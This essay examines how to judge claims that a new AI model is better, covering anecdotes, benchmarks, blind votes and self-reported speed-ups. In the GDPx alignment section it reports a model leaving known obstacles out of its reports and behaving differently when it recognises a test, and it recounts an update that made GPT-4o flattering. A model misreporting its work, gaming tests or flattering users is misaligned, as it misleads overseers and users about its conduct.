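Suppose the two models are equally good, and each finds the right rewrite half the time. The chance that the old one fails and the new one succeeds is

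$$(1-0.5)\times 0.5 = 0.25$$

So even if the new model were no better than the old one, a quarter of single trials would produce Shipper's result and another quarter would produce the opposite. If 200 partners each tried one such problem, about 50 would be impressed by the new model and about 50 would be disappointed. OpenAI would then choose which of their accounts to publish.

The story is still some evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. If GPT-5.4 succeeds 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that the old model fails and the new one succeeds is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. That is about three times the 25% chance if both models succeed half the time. But this comparison holds only if we would have heard about the trial whatever its result. Also, if a tester picks a bug because the old model has already failed on it, an equally good new model will look better half the time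 instead of a quarter of the time.

Repeated runs would help. If both models had an even chance of fixing the bug on each run, GPT-5.5 would succeed in five runs out of five and GPT-5.4 in none about once in a thousand experiments. That result would still cover only one bug. To test a broader claim, Shipper could give both models 30 old bugs from his company's records, picked by date so that nobody's memory of a striking case affects the choice. Only the bugs that exactly one model fixes would help to separate them. If there were ten such bugs and GPT-5.5 fixed nine of them, equally good models would produce a result at least that favorable to GPT-5.5 only about 1% of the time.

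The graders shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, because "the same kind of rewrite" is a loose standard, and a grader who expects the new model to be brilliant may accept a vague resemblance. Graders should also be free to accept a good solution that the engineer didn't think of.

Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes its Senior Engineer Benchmark, which scores how well a model rewrites a badly written program. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 on its best run, Every gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 33.5, and experienced human engineers score in the high 80s and low 90s. The gap between the models is large, but a model that averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, would typically score about 62 on the best of five runs, so the average of all the runs would be a fairer figure.

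GPT-5.5 also did best on this benchmark when it carried out a plan written by Opus 4.7. This fits poorly with Shipper's account, in which the impressive part was deciding what to rewrite. In remarks quoted by The AI Daily Brief, he credited the model with "the assertiveness to go delete a bunch of files, start from scratch". That assertiveness is partly a matter of disposition rather than ability. GPT-5.4 might have managed the rewrite if someone had told it to discard the old code, and one more run with that instruction would have tested this. Even if it had succeeded, GPT-5.5 would still be more useful to anyone who didn't know a rewrite was needed.

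Other early testers saw a less radical change. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-5.5 Review*, called the model a large upgrade that he often couldn't feel, because earlier models already handled most of his work. For most people, he wrote, it was "less about a new kind of capability" than about making existing abilities broader and more dependable. He noticed the improvement mainly on hard or ambiguous tasks, so two honest testers may disagree about a model because only one of them has tasks difficult enough to show the improvement.

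### The model that Every's team didn't adopt

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did better on benchmarks than in users' accounts. It completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that preserves its reasoning. OpenAI reported that its pass rate on a test of legal assignments was more than double that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields such as chip design, finance and biology, with 19.3% against 16.4% for Fable 5.2.

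Every's team of 30 tried Astra 6.2 on their own coding, writing and design work. Their review, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, said that "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2", and nobody who tried it went back to using it. They found its writing worse than before and said that it stopped too soon when building a complete program. Mowshowitz reported that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

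Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think that opinions on social media mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to use, because few of the people posting have problems hard enough to need its full ability. They agree that OpenAI's newest models are "extremely unpleasant to work with".

The satisfied users fit this explanation fairly well. Five of the first nine users Mowshowitz quotes were using Astra for mathematics, proofs or logic. One said it had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Several others had another model give Astra its instructions, so they benefited from its ability without dealing with it themselves.

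But unpleasantness can't explain every complaint. Some are about the work itself, such as when a model stops halfway through a program. Kan and colleagues' subtitle calls the model bad at software engineering, which is a large part of what Every's team does.

We can't use these reports to estimate what share of users were satisfied. They come from people who follow AI closely and chose to post, and Mowshowitz then chose which posts to quote. If 60% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to post, only a third of the posts will be positive. People also judged different versions of the model. One mathematician found it almost unusable until OpenAI updated it.

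Users also bring habits from other models. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, Search Engine Journal's account of OpenAI's developer guide, says the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI advises developers to spell out the finished result they want and which decisions need their input. Some of the early stops that annoyed Every's team may have come from instructions written for a different model. That would make the team's verdict weaker evidence against Astra's ability to build programs, but a model that needs such careful instructions is still harder to delegate to.

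### What GDPx's alignment score measures

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on GDPx's alignment tasks, which test roughly whether a model does what people intend and stays within proper limits. The previous best model, Fable 5.2, scored 9.3%. This result seems to contradict the complaints. If Astra were really four times as good at doing what people intend, it would be strange for so many people to find it bad at that.

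The tasks explain part of the mismatch. In a statement quoted by thezvi, SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asks for permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data. Both behaviors are valuable, but they concern respecting limits and have little to do with inferring an unstated goal. A model that often stops to ask could score well on an insurance claim and still irritate someone who wanted a finished program. Users notice unnecessary questions but not the leaks a model avoids, so their annoyance isn't evidence that the score is wrong.

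Safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block risky requests, may explain some of the rest. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) warn in *GDPx* that classifiers sometimes interfere with the alignment, biology and cybersecurity tasks and lower a model's score. They later found that the classifiers on GPT-6.2 Astra were weaker than those on GPT-6 Astra, although the new model refuses some tasks that the old classifiers blocked. Classifiers are more likely to explain part of the gap than all of it, because to explain all of it they would have to have made Fable 5.2 fail three quarters of the tasks it would otherwise have passed.

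The number of tasks is also small. If GDPx's eleven fields are about equal in size, each has around 19 tasks, and the gap between the two models is about five tasks.

OpenAI found no comparable jump in its own tests. According to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, a benchmark could show an improvement that users never see. The 37.6% is decent evidence that Astra asks permission and protects data in tasks like these, but poor evidence about whether the model understands its users. A company that quoted the figure under the heading "alignment" would be claiming much more than the tasks cover.

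### Feeling faster

People can also be wrong about how much a model helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from the time.

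Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers recorded their own working times, so they had some sense of how long tasks took. It was harder to judge how long the same task would have taken without AI, because they couldn't do it again as if for the first time. Anyone who says that a new model is far better than the last faces a similar difficulty, unless they give both models the same job, as Shipper did.

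The trial has limits. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out, the participants knew when they were using AI, which is unavoidable because there is no placebo for a coding assistant. The programmers also knew their projects so well that a model had less to contribute. Becker and colleagues said that later models might speed up the same people.

In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up and thought it likely that developers were now "more sped up from AI tools" than its early-2025 estimates implied, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. But selection effects made the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. For example, if programmers hold back the tasks they most want AI for because the trial might forbid it, the trial will miss the tasks where AI helps most. The 19% slowdown is therefore no guide to the models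 of late 2026. But skilled people misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is still a reason to distrust reports of speed that nobody has timed.

### Twelve times faster at Anthropic

The most dramatic reports of this kind come from informal votes in October 2026, when Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they voted with emoji reactions on the messaging service Slack. According to The Indian Express, the average was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the votes very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

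The programmers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would only reduce 12 to 8, so it can't by itself explain the gap between 12 and the doubling of pace that METR estimated for the company.

The difference between personal speed and company speed can account for much more. If half of a research project is waiting for training runs, and a model makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. How people use the time they save also matters. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Someone who runs twelve experiments in the time one used to take may sincerely report being 12 times as productive, but many of the eleven extra experiments probably weren't worth two days of work.

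The doubling since Mythos 5 could be more informative than the 12, because the exaggeration would cancel out if the same people voted both times and exaggerated by the same proportion. Emoji votes don't establish either condition.

### Blind preference votes

Hiding the models' names removes one source of bias. In a blind preference vote, a person types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and picks the better one. Testers can turn many such votes into a rating $s$ for each model with the logistic curve that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index:

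$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

Users' votes reflect qualities that an answer key leaves out, such as whether an explanation is clear or an email has the right tone. They are also based on requests that people really make. But voters usually see one short exchange and seldom check the facts, so their votes reveal little about how well a model would handle a six-hour programming job or whether it states mistakes confidently.

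Style and length can distort them badly. Suppose voters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A new model that always writes more will then win 60% of the votes without being any better. Testers can correct for this by adding the difference in length $\ell$ to the formula, with a number $\gamma$ that they estimate from the votes:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

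If voters had the same preference for longer answers, a model that wins 65% of votes with longer answers would win only about 55% with answers as long as its rival's. Correcting for length can go too far, since an answer is sometimes longer because it covers something the other one missed.

Removing a model's name does not always hide which model it is. OpenAI's guides describe GPT-6 Astra as fond of lists and tables and GPT-6.2 Astra as briefer by default, so a regular user could probably tell them apart. Hiding the name also does not remove the effect of flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more inclined to please its users, even by validating their doubts or fuelling their anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like the answers as one of the signals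 the company considers in training. The more a developer trains a model to be liked, the less users' votes for the answers they like can show about its other qualities.

Small preferences also take many votes to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a true preference $p$ from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

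independent votes, leaving out ties.

| Share of votes the new model would win in the long run | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

A team of 30 people who each vote once can therefore detect only a very strong preference. A result of 55% could mean that the new model is slightly better at everything, or that it is no different on nine requests out of ten and wins every time on the tenth. Only the second would suggest a new ability, and readers can't tell from the total which is true.

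Shumer wrote that people wouldn't need GPT-5.5's extra ability 99% of the time. If the model won every vote on the remaining 1% of requests and half of all the others, it would win 50.5% overall, and testers would need nearly 80,000 votes to detect that lead. A blind vote on ordinary requests could easily miss the kind of ability that a new-class claim is about. Testers would need far fewer votes if they used only difficult requests, provided that voters can judge the answers.

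### Finding what no test covers

A benchmark measures only what its makers thought to test, whereas someone using a model for real work may find an ability or a fault that nobody was looking for. For this reason, OpenAI has its experts use each model before launch, in sessions it calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated evaluations and comparisons between groups of users might miss. These checks are no guarantee, since OpenAI still released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

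Reviewers sometimes notice that a model has become worse in ways that wouldn't show up in benchmark scores. Reviewers at Every called Claude Opus 4.7 the best coding model they had tested on well-specified tasks, but complained that it "won't fill in the gaps for you anymore". A benchmark made of well-specified tasks would have shown only the improvement.

How much someone has used a model matters less than what they compared it with. The newsletter Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra "one of a new class of models" after using more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, but that experience doesn't show how earlier models would have done on the same tasks. Willison (2026) ran a much smaller test that did include a comparison. He asked GPT-6 Astra to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at five levels of reasoning effort, and put the results in a grid beside drawings from three GPT-5.6 models. He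 found Astra's much better, and thought even the best from GPT-5.6 Sol was still clearly a bunch of abstract shapes. He knew which model had made each drawing, and pelicans are a narrow subject, but readers can look at the grid and judge the drawings themselves.

An impression becomes more useful once someone turns it into a task that other models can attempt. Shumer reported that GPT-5.5 found real security flaws in code where earlier GPT models and Opus had found none. Running all of those models repeatedly on the same code would test his report. Every's benchmark has already allowed such a comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 on it, and Claude Opus 4.8 later took first place. Shipper's praise of GPT-5.5's "conceptual clarity" can't be compared with a later model's result in this way.
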